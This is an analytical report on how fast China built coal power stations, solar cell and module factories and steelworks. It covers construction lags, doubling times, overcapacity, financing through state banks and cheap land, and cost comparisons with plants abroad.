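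Three state-owned groups, in Harbin, Shanghai and Sichuan, made most of the boilers, turbines and generators. They had licensed American designs for 300 and 600 MW units in the early 1980s, and in the 2000s they worked with Japanese and European firms on larger, more efficient models. *Cleaner coal plants find a home in China* (International Herald Tribune, 2009) reported that by May 2009 China was building one station a month that used extremely hot steam and was driving down the cost of such stations, while Americans were still debating whether to build one.

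The construction lag is the time between spending resources on a plant and the plant's first output. For a large Chinese coal unit it is probably two to two and a half years. *Built to peak* (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026) traces the coal stations that opened in 2025 to permits from 2022 and 2023, so they took two to three years from permit to opening. CREA found that many of the 2022 projects went from permit to construction within months. The lag was similar at the older Yuhuan station in Zhejiang, which has China's first 1 GW unit of the most efficient type. Work there began in mid-2004, and the first unit started up in November 2006.

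The Council's figures allow a rougher check. When building is steady, the average time a plant spends under construction equals the capacity under construction divided by the capacity completed per year. China had 83.8 GW of thermal capacity under construction at the end of 2007 and 69.1 GW a year later, and finished 65.5 GW during 2008. That gives about 14 months, which is too short to be the full lag. The Council probably missed projects that owners had started without approval, so 14 months is best read as a lower bound.

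Western coal units took longer. The 600 MW Turk plant in Arkansas, the first American station of the same type as Yuhuan, took about four years and opened in December 2012. Datteln 4, a 1.1 GW unit in Germany, took 13 years, from 2007 to 2020, partly because a court struck down its planning permission. Most of the delay at Datteln was unrelated to construction speed, so a fair comparison is about two years in China against four at Turk.

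Chinese crews could also finish several units at one site almost together. At the Lüsigang station in Jiangsu, three 600 MW units entered service between 6 and 31 March of one year, each after a week-long trial at full load. Electricity Forum's *Two large coal plants begin operations in China* reports that this was a national record. The record is for commissioning only, as the units had been under construction side by side for much longer.

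In December 2002 China's government also split up the State Power Corporation, which owned almost half of the country's generating capacity and nearly all of its grid, into two grid companies and five generating groups of roughly 30 GW each. The generating groups were all state-owned, but they competed for sites and market share. Kahrl (2016), in *Coal-Fired Generation Overcapacity in China*, writes that because shortages had long been normal, generating companies built new units, and officials approved them, "largely without considering whether they were needed".

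Net growth in capacity rose from 18 GW in 2002 to 107 GW in 2006, and competition among the five groups probably contributed. But the split took effect just as the country ran short of electricity, and a monopoly would have ordered more stations too, so the timing cannot show how much the reform mattered.

### The shortages of 2003 to 2005

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, China had more power stations than it needed. Running hours fell to 4,393 in 1999, the lowest in more than 20 years, and officials largely stopped approving new coal stations for about three years. Because stations took two years or more to build, the ones not started during that pause were missing in 2002 to 2004.

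Demand recovered just as the heavy-industry boom began. *The Coal Industry in China and secondarily India*, an MIT paper from 2006, reports that generation grew by 15.2% in 2003 and 14.8% in 2004. Capacity grew more slowly, by 10% and 13%. Stations had little room to increase their running hours, and more than 20 provinces rationed electricity. Officials estimated the shortfall in the summer of 2004 at around 30 GW, or about 7% of national capacity. Factories on the coast moved shifts to nights and weekends, and many bought diesel generators.

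The Council also records the combined rated power of the country's electrical equipment, such as motors and electric furnaces. This total rose from 729 GW in 2000 to 1,612 GW in 2005, a 121% increase, while generating capacity rose by 62%. The total jumped by 34% in 2004, so some of the increase may come from a change in counting. Over the full 15 years, rated power doubled every 5.0 years, while generating capacity doubled every 6.6 years.

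Heavy industry used 60% of China's electricity in 2006 and accounted for 72% of the growth in use in 2007.

China added about 70 GW of capacity in 2005 and 104 GW in 2006. Asia Pulse's *China's Installed Power Capacity Exceeds 600 GWs in 2006* (2007) reports the Council's statement that the pressure on supply had eased further that year. Relief came about three years after the shortages began, roughly the time needed to approve, order and build a station. The shortages partly support forecasters who expect power to be the slowest sector in a robot economy. However, much of the gap came from the decision to stop approving stations around 1999, so it is weak evidence of how fast firms could have built them.

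### Falling running hours after 2011

Chinese firms kept building at the pace of the shortage years long after the shortages had ended. Average running hours recovered after the 2008 financial crisis, reaching 4,730 a year in 2011, then fell every year to 3,988 in 2015, or 46% utilisation. Capacity grew by 10.6% in 2015, although electricity use grew by less than 1% and industry and construction used slightly less than the year before.

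The growing share of wind and solar stations, which run for fewer hours than coal stations because they depend on the weather, explains only part of the fall in average running hours. Thermal stations' hours also fell, from about 5,280 in 2011 to 4,370 in 2015, calculated by dividing thermal generation by average thermal capacity. That is a drop of 17%, slightly more than the 16% drop for all stations. Coal stations stood idle more often because hydro, wind, nuclear and solar power met two-thirds of the growth in generation over those four years, while companies kept opening coal units.

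Kahrl compared available capacity with peak demand and estimated that China had 25% to 28% more capacity than it needed at the peak in 2014. American planners typically aim for 15%. He concluded that existing coal stations would probably suffice until at least 2020. His estimate of the 2014 surplus is persuasive, but his forecast assumed that demand would grow by about 1% a year. Electricity use grew by more than 5% a year between 2015 and 2025, faster than the 4% in his high scenario, so China needed the surplus capacity sooner than he expected.

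### Additions since 2015

China added about 121 GW of capacity in 2016 and about 550 GW in 2025, when wind and solar made up 80% of additions, according to Ding, Sun and Yang's report for state television, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (2026). China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind in 2025, and its total capacity was 3,890 GW at the end of that year (pv magazine, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026). The total reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026 (WAM, *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts*, 2026). In July, the Council expected about 400 GW of additions for the full year (Sxcoal, *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY*, 2026), so 2026 will probably fall short of the 2025 record.

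Capacity doubled every 7.4 years between 2015 and 2025, slightly more slowly than in the previous 15 years. It grew by 16.1% in 2025, which would double it in 4.6 years, and by 10.9% in the year to October 2026, which would take 6.7 years. Based on figures in Global Times' *China ranks first globally in electricity generating capacity, above 4 billion kilowatts* (2026), capacity took eight years to double from 1,000 to 2,000 GW and a little over six to double from 2,000 to 4,000 GW. The article lists the time taken to add each thousand gigawatts, which makes the acceleration look more dramatic because each thousand is a smaller share of the total than the one before. The second thousand took eight years, the third took four years and four months, and the fourth took less than two years.

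A gigawatt of solar also produces much less electricity than a gigawatt of coal. In 2015, solar stations ran for the equivalent of 1,225 hours at full capacity and wind farms for 1,724, while thermal stations ran for 4,364. At those 2015 rates, the 434 GW of solar and wind that China added in 2025 would generate about 590 TWh a year. The 92 GW of thermal stations it added in 2006 would generate about 520 TWh at that year's 5,612 hours. The 2025 additions would therefore produce only about 15% more electricity than the 2006 additions, despite having almost five times the capacity.

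Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) shows the same gap across the whole system, with wind and solar at 47.3% of capacity but 22% of generation. Average running hours fell to 3,119 in 2025, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：去年末全國累計發電裝機容量同比增16%* (2026), and WAM reports a further fall in 2026. Electricity use rose from 5,693 TWh in 2015 to more than 10,000 TWh in 2025, a doubling time of about 12 years. Capacity growth since 2015 therefore considerably overstates the growth in energy supply. Chinese factories made the shift to solar possible by mass-producing cheap panels.

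Coal construction has also revived. Qin and colleagues count 78 GW of new coal stations in 2025, the most in a decade, including 52 units of 1 GW or more, or one a week. *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) puts the world total at 97 GW, so China built about four-fifths of it. Officials had approved many of these stations after power shortages in 2021 and 2022, which Qin and colleagues blame mainly on an inflexible grid rather than too few stations. By the time the stations opened, demand for coal power had stopped growing, and coal generation fell by about 1% in 2025. Another 291 GW is under construction or has permits. If firms finish all of it, close no stations and generate no more electricity from coal than they do now, the average coal station would run for about 3,700 hours a year, down from about 4,500 over the past decade.

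## Why did solar manufacturing double so much faster than steel?

Chinese factories made about 3 megawatts (MW) of solar cells in 2000 and about 41,000 MW in 2015. Solar output doubled every 1.1 years on average, compared with every 5.6 years for steel.

Manufacturers make solar panels in four stages. Chemical plants make polysilicon, which is silicon more than 99.999% pure. Other factories melt it, grow it into blocks and saw the blocks into thin wafers. Cell makers add a trace of another element, such as phosphorus, to one face of each wafer, so that sunlight drives a current through it, and attach metal contacts. Finally, module makers solder the cells together and seal them behind glass to make a panel, which the industry calls a module. Firms measure output in watts, based on the power their products deliver in standard bright sunlight.

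The output figures below for 2000 to 2013 come from Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition*, which draws on trade databases. The later output figures come from *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2015* (Lv, Xu and Wang, 2016), written for the International Energy Agency's solar programme. The module prices also come from that report, except the 2007 price, which comes from *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2011* (Xu, Dou and colleagues, 2012).

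| Year | Chinese cell output (MW) | Share of world output | Module price in China (yuan per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3 | 1% | |
| 2001 | 3 | 1% | |
| 2002 | 10 | 2% | |
| 2003 | 13 | 2% | |
| 2004 | 40 | 3% | |
| 2005 | 128 | 7% | |
| 2006 | 342 | 14% | |
| 2007 | 1,193 | 29% | 36 |
| 2008 | 2,536 | 33% | |
| 2009 | 5,193 | 41% | 19 |
| 2010 | 12,882 | 49% | 13 |
| 2011 | 24,339 | 60% | 9 |
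| 2012 | 24,139 | 61% | 4.5 |
| 2013 | 26,871 | 60% | 4 |
| 2014 | about 33,000 | | 3.8 |
| 2015 | about 41,000 | 66% | 3.6 |

| Window | Start (MW) | End (MW) | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | 3 | 128 | 75% | 11 months |
| 2005 to 2010 | 128 | 12,882 | 92% | 9 months |
| 2010 to 2015 | 12,882 | 41,000 | 23% | 3.0 years |
| 2000 to 2015 | 3 | 41,000 | 63% | 1.1 years |

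China's solar cell output doubled nearly 14 times in 15 years, while its steel output doubled a little over two and a half times. Almost all of the solar doublings came before 2012. Between 2011 and 2015, the doubling time for cell output was 5.3 years, about the same as steel's 15-year average.

The early figures agree with other counts. World of Renewables, a trade site, gives 3 MW for 2001 and 1,070 MW for 2007. The 2010 figure is less certain. Xu and colleagues report that cell output rose 68% to 13,000 MW in 2011, which implies only 7,700 MW in 2010, and Beijing Review (2013) gives 8,000 MW. With 7,700 MW, output doubled every 10 months from 2005 to 2010 and every 2.1 years from 2010 to 2015. But the 13,000 MW may be too low, because Xu and colleagues also put Chinese module output in 2011 at 21,000 MW. Module makers would have needed about 8,000 MW of foreign cells, and Taiwan, the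 largest producer outside the mainland, made under 5,000 MW that year. The true 2010 figure probably lies between 7,700 MW and the figure used here.

### A tiny starting base

In 2000, China made only enough solar cells to cover three or four football pitches with panels. Output doubled more than five times by 2005, but this required adding only 125 MW of annual production. In 2008 a German firm opened a single module factory in Wismar that could process 150 MW a year, more than China's entire cell output in 2005. Chinese steelmakers, by contrast, had to add 127 million tonnes of annual production to double their output once.

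Solar's small base explains much of its rapid growth until about 2006. It explains less of the later growth, because output still grew by 89% in 2011, when China was already the world's largest producer.

### Subsidised demand abroad

Until the late 1990s, people installed solar panels almost only in places without a grid connection, such as remote houses. In 2000 Germany introduced a feed-in tariff, a fixed price that grid companies had to pay for solar electricity. Owners of new panels received about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price. Spain and other countries followed. *The Compressed Development of China's Photovoltaic Industry* (Marukawa, 2012) reports that world demand grew by 53% a year from 2000 to 2010, a doubling time of 1.6 years.

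Chinese solar firms exported 98% of their output in 2008, according to *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010). In 2010 Germany installed about 7,000 MW of panels, 41% of the world total, while China installed 500 MW. *Climate Technology and Development Case* (2018) contrasts this reliance on exports with the usual path of a new industry in a poorer country, which first supplies a protected home market and exports later.

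China's output in each industry grew because the world market grew and because China's share of it rose. From 2000 to 2010, world solar cell output rose 95-fold, or 6.6 doublings, and China's share rose from 1.1% to 49%, which added another 5.5 doublings. Steel's smaller increase between 2000 and 2015 came from 0.9 doublings of the world market and 1.7 doublings of China's share. The biggest difference between the two industries was therefore in market growth. After China reached 60% of world cell output in 2011, further gains in share could add less than one doubling, even with a complete monopoly.

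Demand that depended on subsidies could also fall quickly. Spain installed about 2,900 MW of solar in 2008, 43% of the world total. After the government capped the subsidy scheme, installations dropped to about 60 MW in 2009.

### Ready-made production lines

A new firm could buy all the machines for a cell or module factory from one supplier, which also trained the staff. De la Tour and colleagues counted the suppliers of these turnkey lines in 2009 and compared the four stages of production.

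| Stage | China's share of world output, 2007 | Suppliers of turnkey lines, 2009 | Plant cost per 100 MW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2.5% | | about $126 million |
| Ingots and wafers | under 5% | 1 for ingots, 9 for wafers | $95 million |
| Cells | 27% | 15 | $125 million |
| Modules | 27% | 26 | $25 million |

The polysilicon cost assumes that each watt needs 9 grams of silicon, the world average that Xu and colleagues give.

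Chinese firms grew first in the stages where they could buy complete production lines. Yingli, later one of the largest manufacturers, ordered a cell line from the American firm GT Solar in 2002 and bought a wafer line in 2003, according to Industrial Info Resources. De la Tour and colleagues also found that 61% of board members at the three largest firms had studied or worked abroad. The founder of Suntech, then the largest firm, had trained at an Australian university. Licences for foreign patents played almost no part.

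Polysilicon plants were harder to build and run than those for the other stages, so Chinese firms imported most of their polysilicon at first. In 2011 they still imported 64,600 tonnes, 43% of their supply. The doubling times of nine to eleven months therefore apply to the easiest stages of the chain. A country that had to build all four stages itself would have grown more slowly.

Chinese steelmakers and boiler makers had also adopted foreign technology, so access to it explains less of the gap between solar and steel than demand does. But a beginner could run a purchased solar cell line, while a steelworks needs experienced operators and a large site.

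### Quick and cheap factories

The Wismar module factory took ten months to build and cost €23 million, close to de la Tour and colleagues' figure for the same capacity. Cell factories took about a year. Polysilicon plants took two to three years, about as long as a large coal power unit.

For much of the period, output doubled in less time than it took to build a factory. When a factory took ten months to build and output doubled in nine, firms must have had slightly more capacity under construction than in operation. Their own profits could not have paid for that, but investors were willing to, and the sums were small. In December 2005 Suntech raised about $400 million in its first share sale in New York. At $125 million per 100 MW, that would have bought cell lines for 320 MW, two and a half times China's entire output that year.

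Solar factories also needed less capital for each dollar of sales. At the 2007 price of 36 yuan, or about $4.70, per watt, 100 MW of modules sold for about $470 million. Plants to make that much each year cost about $370 million for all four stages, or 79 cents per dollar of yearly sales. A module factory alone cost 5 cents per dollar. The steel company Shougang spent about 68 billion yuan on its coastal works at Caofeidian, which can make 9.7 million tonnes a year. That was 7,000 yuan per tonne of capacity. Steel sold for about 4,000 to 4,500 yuan a tonne, so each yuan of yearly sales needed about 1.6 yuan of plant. Caofeidian was expensive, and small private mills cost less.

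This advantage depended on high module prices, and by 2011 the price had fallen to 9 yuan. At 2007 plant costs, each dollar of solar sales would then have needed about $2.70 of capital. The actual figure was lower because plants had also become cheaper, partly because Chinese firms now made most of the equipment.

### Falling costs

Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of a product falls each time cumulative output, meaning everything ever made, doubles:

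cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

At a 20% learning rate, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%. Ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original cost, so a module that cost $4.00 per watt would cost 43 cents. The world had made 1,442 MW of cells by the end of 2000, so the tenth doubling from there came at about 1,480 GW. Cumulative installations probably passed that total in 2023, since pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025) puts them at more than 2,260 GW by the end of 2024.

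Steel gains little from this effect, even at the same learning rate, because its cumulative output doubles slowly. The world had made roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel by 2000, and steelmakers needed about two decades to double that total. At 20% per doubling, their costs would have fallen by only a fifth over those two decades. Cumulative solar output doubled more than five times between 2000 and 2010.

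Lower costs let solar grow faster because each euro of subsidy bought more panels. The extra sales then lowered costs further. Some of the savings came from using less material. Xu and colleagues report that the leading Chinese makers had cut silicon use to 6 grams per watt by 2011.

Solar module prices fell tenfold between 2007 and 2015 while cumulative world output doubled about 4.6 times. That implies a fall of about 40% per doubling, compared with a long-run average of about 20%. Part of the fall was not due to learning, because a polysilicon shortage had made modules unusually expensive in 2007 and a glut had made them unusually cheap by 2015. Climate Policy Initiative's *Survey of Photovoltaic Industry and Policy in Germany and China* (2011) examined an earlier two-year period in which the price of Chinese modules in Germany dropped by 48%. It attributed some of this drop to shrinking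 profit margins, but more to real savings that came with larger production. The long-run average is a safer figure for forecasts.

### The shakeout of 2011 to 2013

Firms had built factories expecting European demand to keep growing. In 2011 the world made about 41 GW of cells and installed 30 GW. European governments were cutting their feed-in tariffs, and installations in the European Union fell from 22 GW in 2011 to under 10 GW in 2013. Chinese module prices fell from 13 yuan per watt in 2010 to 4.5 yuan in 2012.

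Xu and colleagues cite a survey which found that more than half of China's small and medium-sized module makers had stopped production by the end of 2011, and another 30% had cut output sharply. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports that the number of Chinese cell and module makers fell from 300 to fewer than 100. Suntech lost $1 billion in 2011, and its main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in March 2013 after the parent company failed to repay $541 million of bonds. LDK, one of the largest wafer makers, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2014.

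Trade duties made the shakeout worse. In late 2012 the United States set anti-dumping duties of 18% to 250% on Chinese cells, and added about 15% to offset Chinese subsidies. The European Union threatened duties averaging 47.6% in 2013, but most Chinese exporters instead accepted a minimum price of 56 euro cents per watt and a yearly limit of about 7 GW. The duties probably did not cause the shakeout, because most of the fall in prices and many of the closures came before them.

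Cell production barely fell, even though two-thirds of the firms disappeared. It was 24.3 GW in 2011, 24.1 GW in 2012 and 26.9 GW in 2013. Surviving firms bought some of the bankrupt ones and kept their factories running. Growth resumed after China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011 and became the largest market. By 2015 Chinese buyers took a third of the country's modules, and Japan had become the largest foreign customer. Module factories were still running at only 65% of capacity that year, producing 45.8 GW with a capacity of 71 GW.

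### Growth since 2015

Output grew quickly again once the industry was large. Axis Intelligence's *China Solar Statistics 2026* (2026), a market-research page, puts Chinese module output in 2025 at 620 GW and capacity at 1,100 GW. It is a weaker source than the energy agency's surveys, but its output figure is plausible given that manufacturers shipped 706 GW worldwide that year, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. The figures for 2020 and 2023 below come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association.

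| Window | Module output at start (GW) | Module output at end (GW) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | 45.8 | about 125 | 3.5 years |
| 2020 to 2023 | about 125 | about 500 | 1.5 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | about 500 | about 620 | 6.4 years |
| 2015 to 2025 | 45.8 | about 620 | 2.7 years |

Over the decade as a whole, solar output doubled in less than half the time steel took from 2000 to 2015. Capacity grew slightly faster than output and doubled every 2.5 years. The fourfold rise between 2020 and 2023 is especially useful as a benchmark because it started at a level 40,000 times larger than China's output in 2000, so a small starting base cannot explain it.

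The solar module industry grew much more slowly in money than in watts. At 3.6 yuan per watt, the modules made in 2015 were worth about 165 billion yuan. At the 2025 price reported by TaiyangNews, $0.09 or about 0.65 yuan per watt, that year's output was worth about 400 billion yuan. The value of output doubled only every 7.8 years, although it was higher around 2023, before prices collapsed. China's steel output in 2000 was worth roughly 320 billion yuan, so module making took until the 2020s to reach the size steel had when its boom began.

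### Overcapacity and losses today

Chinese module factories ran at about 56% of capacity in 2025. Their 1,100 GW of capacity was well above the 698 GW of world installations reported in TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS*. About 60% of those installations were in China, according to IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), so the industry no longer depends mainly on foreign buyers.

Most Chinese solar manufacturers are losing money. In pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026), the International Energy Agency puts the combined net loss of the major Chinese makers at about $4.4 billion in 2024 and almost $5.5 billion in 2025. Tongwei and Longi, two of the largest, made 13.6 billion and 10.8 billion yuan in 2023, then lost 7.0 billion and 8.6 billion yuan in 2024. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports that Tongwei expected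 to lose 9 to 10 billion yuan in 2025 and Longi 6 to 6.5 billion.

The losses have continued in 2026. Module prices have risen 10% to 30% from their 2025 level, but not enough to restore profits. *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the leading listed firms lost a combined total of more than 10 billion yuan in the first half of the year.

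Firms have been slow to close factories. Grist's *China’s solar industry is losing money. The country is doubling down anyway* reports that regional governments, which invested heavily in solar, are reluctant to let local producers shrink, and some manufacturers have built factories illegally. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that Chinese capacity could double again if firms build every factory they have announced.

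Demand is unlikely to absorb that much capacity soon. PV Tech reports that the medium scenario from SolarPower Europe, an industry association, has installations falling 8% worldwide and 24% in China in 2026. If that happens, Chinese module output will probably fall too, after rising every year since the shakeout.

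## What let China build so fast, and why did the growth stop?

China put a very large share of each year's output into new buildings and machines, and for most of the period each yuan it invested added a lot of production. A short formula from growth economics connects the two:

g = s / v − d

Here g is the economy's growth rate and s is the investment rate, the share of a year's national output spent on new buildings, machines and infrastructure. The capital-output ratio, v, is the value of buildings and machines needed to produce one unit of output a year, and d is the share of existing buildings and machines that wears out each year.

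The formula follows from bookkeeping. A country that owns capital worth K and produces Y in a year adds sY of new capital and loses dK to wear. Its capital therefore grows by (sY − dK) / K, which equals s/v − d because K = vY. As long as v stays constant, output grows at the same rate as capital.

With s = 0.45, v = 3 and d = 0.05, investment adds 15% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. With an investment rate of 0.20, roughly that of the United States, growth falls to 1.7% and the doubling time rises to 42 years. Growth falls proportionally more than the investment rate because the country has to replace worn-out capital before it can expand.

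### The Chinese values

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *China's Steel Industry* (2010) reports that China's investment rate rose from about 30% to about 45% of national output over three decades. The table below uses rounded investment rates and official growth figures. Nobody observes v directly. Statisticians estimate a country's capital by adding up past investment and subtracting wear at an assumed rate, so the last two columns give the v that the formula implies at two plausible rates.

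| Years | Investment rate s | Growth a year | Doubling time | Implied v if d = 0.05 | Implied v if d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007 | about 0.38 | 10.8% | 6.8 years | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 2008 to 2011 | about 0.43 | 9.8% | 7.4 years | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 2012 to 2015 | about 0.44 | 7.5% | 9.5 years | 3.5 | 2.5 |

At either wear rate, China needed 40% to 50% more capital per unit of output at the end of the period than at the start, because it was investing more and growing more slowly. Official statistics probably overstate recent growth, but the economists who re-estimated output from tax receipts also concluded that the official investment rate was about 7 percentage points too high by 2016. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the ratio hardly changes.

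The formula leaves out the time it takes to build. If every project takes two years to start producing, this year's new capital comes from investment made two years ago, when the economy was smaller, and the growth rate solves g = (s/v) × e^(−2g) − d. With the same round numbers, growth falls from 10% to 7.8% and the doubling time rises from about seven years to almost nine.

A single industry can grow much faster than the whole economy by drawing investment from other industries. SteelWeek's *Around 13mt of Chinese capacity shut down* (2004) puts investment in Chinese steel at 135 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2004, up 40% from a year earlier, or about 180 billion yuan at an annual rate. Steel output rose by between 72 and 83 million tonnes in 2005, so each extra tonne of yearly output cost roughly 2,200 to 2,500 yuan, or $270 to $300. This is a rough estimate, because some of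 the money went into rolling mills and repairs, and firms had paid for some of the new furnaces before 2004.

*China Steel Industry in "Indiscriminate Self Destruction" Mode* (Packard, 2013) puts peak steelmaking profits at 1,000 yuan per tonne. At that profit, an owner would have recovered the plant's cost of 2,500 yuan per tonne of annual capacity in two and a half years, and could have expanded by 40% a year without a loan. Few firms earned peak profits for long, and most also borrowed.

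### Savings, credit and land

National saving in China rose from a little over a third of output in 2000 to about half by 2008, so the country could pay for its own investment without foreign lenders. Households kept most of their savings in state-owned banks, and the central bank capped the interest those banks paid. In 2004 a one-year deposit earned about 2% while consumer prices rose by 3.9%, so deposits lost purchasing power. Firms could borrow for a year at a little over 5% while factory-gate prices rose by about 6%, so their loans cost them nothing after inflation.

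Land was also cheap for politically connected firms, because the state owns urban land and local officials sell the right to use it. Ting Chen and James Kung found that between 2004 and 2012, firms linked to members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, paid less than half what other firms paid for land of similar quality.

Fortier and Wen (2016) argue in *The Visible Hand* that state banks and public land were central to the boom. In their account, the government used both to create one of the largest markets for manufactured goods in history, which gave firms a reason to enter it and adopt better technology.

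### Competition between local governments

Fortier and Wen also argue that local officials acted as a class of "public merchants" who competed with other towns and provinces to attract investment. Officials offered firms low taxes and cheap land, and lost their posts if the local economy did badly. Steelworks were attractive because they brought jobs and tax revenue.

The Tieben steel mill in Jiangsu province shows how local officials could help a company avoid central review. According to China Daily (2004), the private company Jiangsu Tieben Iron planned a 10.6 billion yuan plant that would make 8.4 million tonnes of steel a year, and began construction in June 2003. The company occupied 436 hectares illegally, had no environmental permit and used forged documents to obtain large loans, and some local officials took part. Local officials had approved the project in 22 pieces, each small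 enough to avoid review in Beijing. The central government halted construction in the spring of 2004.

Beijing stopped Tieben but could not contain the steel boom. It forced the closure of 12.9 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity in the first ten months of 2004, according to SteelWeek, but investment in the industry kept rising. In 2010 it set a target for the ten largest steelmakers to raise their share of output from 44% to 60% by 2015. Their share instead fell to about 34% because smaller firms grew faster.

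Economists disagree about how much credit the state deserves. Loren Brandt and Thomas Rawski, in their chapter of Ma and von Glahn's *The Cambridge Economic History of China*, argue that China's growth has come mainly from decentralised initiative and has sped up when the state was weak or in retreat. They point to the return to household farming after 1978 and the limits on state control that China accepted when it joined the World Trade Organization. Wu (2011), in *Rethinking China's Path of Industrialization*, argues that state-led industrialisation is inherently inefficient. He projected forward the 1950s trend in income per person, which grew 4.6% a year, and found that China stayed below that trend for most of the following decades and returned to it only around 2005. The 1950s set a high baseline, since the country was recovering from a long war.

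The steel industry fits parts of both accounts. State banks and local governments supplied the credit and land, but local officials and private owners decided to build, often against Beijing's instructions. Wu criticizes the system's waste, but a wasteful system can still build very quickly.

### Workers and foreign technology

Farming employed half of China's workers in 2000 and 28% in 2015, a drop of about 140 million people. Firms could therefore staff new factories and building sites for years without raising wages much. This kept v low, because a factory with enough workers to run day and night produces more from the same machines. The migrants also needed housing, which added to the demand for steel and cement.

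Chinese steelmakers started by buying foreign equipment. Japan's Nippon Steel supplied the design and most of the machinery for the Baoshan works near Shanghai, where construction began in December 1978 and the first blast furnace started up in 1985. After 2000 some firms bought entire plants second-hand. Shagang, a private steelmaker in Jiangsu, bought a closed steelworks in Dortmund from the German company ThyssenKrupp, and about a thousand Chinese workers took it apart and shipped some 250,000 tonnes of it home.

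Chinese engineering firms later designed and built large plants themselves. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that local companies designed, engineered and built the Zhanjiang works of Baosteel, the company that runs Baoshan. The plant has two 5,050-cubic-metre furnaces, among the largest in the world. It cost about $6 billion and makes about 9 million tonnes of steel a year, which works out to about $670 per tonne of annual output.

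### How long a steelworks took and what it cost

The coastal steelworks at Caofeidian is the best-documented Chinese case. Global Energy Monitor's *Shougang Jingtang United Iron & Steel Co Ltd* reports that planners approved the project in February 2005, construction began on 12 March 2007 and the first blast furnace started on 21 May 2009. The second furnace started on 26 June 2010, according to SteelOrbis' *Shougang Jingtang starts production at blast furnace No. 2* (2010). From the start of construction, the first furnace took 26 months and the whole phase took 39. The owners had planned to finish the first half by the end of 2008, according to SteelOrbis' *Caofeidian project commences work on February 26* (2007), so the first furnace was about five months late.

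ThyssenKrupp built a comparable mill in Brazil at almost the same time. It laid the foundation stone at the end of September 2006 (ThyssenKrupp, 2010) and fired the first furnace in July 2010 (AIST, *Second Blast Furnace Fired Up at ThyssenKrupp CSA in Brazil*). Recycling Today puts the budget at €5.2 billion, or $6.82 billion.

The table compares these plants with the second phase of Caofeidian and two Indian projects that began this year. Steel Technology's *China begins construction of coastal steel project* (2015) describes the Caofeidian phase, and the Indian figures come from SMM's *AM/NS India launches new steel plant project, targeting start-up in Q1 2029* (2026) and Mysteel's *JSW Steel starts construction of 13.2 mln t/y greenfield plant* (2026).

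| Plant | Construction start | Capacity (million tonnes a year) | Cost per tonne of capacity | Time to first iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tieben, China | 2003 | 8.4 (planned) | $150 (planned) | halted in 2004 |
| ThyssenKrupp, Brazil | 2006 | 5.0 | $1,360 | 46 months |
| Caofeidian phase one, China | 2007 | 9.7 | $900 | 26 months |
| Caofeidian phase two, China | 2015 | 9.4 | $720 (planned) | |
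| AM/NS, India | 2026 | 8.2 | $915 to $975 (planned) | about 3 years (planned) |
| JSW Paradeep, India | 2026 | 13.2 | $515 (planned) | built in phases |

Caofeidian cost about two-thirds as much per tonne as the Brazilian mill and produced its first iron in a little over half the time. The Brazilian mill's cost included a port terminal, but the mill made only slabs, which other mills had to roll into finished steel. The Indian plans look cheap by comparison, since $900 in 2007 is worth about $1,400 today. If Indian firms keep to these budgets, China's cost advantage in steel was not unique, but the budgets are only targets and big projects often go over budget.

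The gap in aluminium is larger. Wittbecker's *Why China's aluminum capex stays so low* puts the cost of expanding a smelter in Xinjiang at $1,556 per tonne, compared with $3,500 to $4,000 for the cheapest plants outside China.

Chinese builders were fastest when they added a furnace to an existing site. SteelOrbis reports that Xuanhua Iron and Steel built a 2,500 cubic metre blast furnace in 12 months, from March 2007 to March 2008, for 1.05 billion yuan. SteelOrbis' *Huaigang Special Steel's No. 1 blast furnace starts production* (2024) reports that a more recent furnace, which makes 1.75 million tonnes of iron a year, took 14 months, with construction starting in May 2023 and full production reached by the end of July 2024.

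National statistics allow a check on these individual cases. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Construction Size of Main Production Capacity in the Whole Country (2007)*, crews worked on 80.1 million tonnes of steel capacity in 2007, of which they started 39.4 million and finished 28.6 million that year. So 40.7 million tonnes were already in progress in January, and 51.5 million were still in progress in December. Dividing the average, 46 million, by the 28.6 million finished gives a building time of 1.6 years. The table below repeats the calculation for other industries and for 2009, using the bureau's *Construction Size of Main Production Capacity in the Whole Country (2009)*.

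| Industry | Building time, 2007 | Building time, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Steelmaking | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| Thermal power | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Coal mining | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |

The method assumes that the bureau's total includes plants finished during the year. If it doesn't, steel plants took 2.6 years to build in 2007 and 2.0 in 2009. The assumption is probably right, because it gives a build time for thermal power that matches the two to two and a half years that individual coal stations took.

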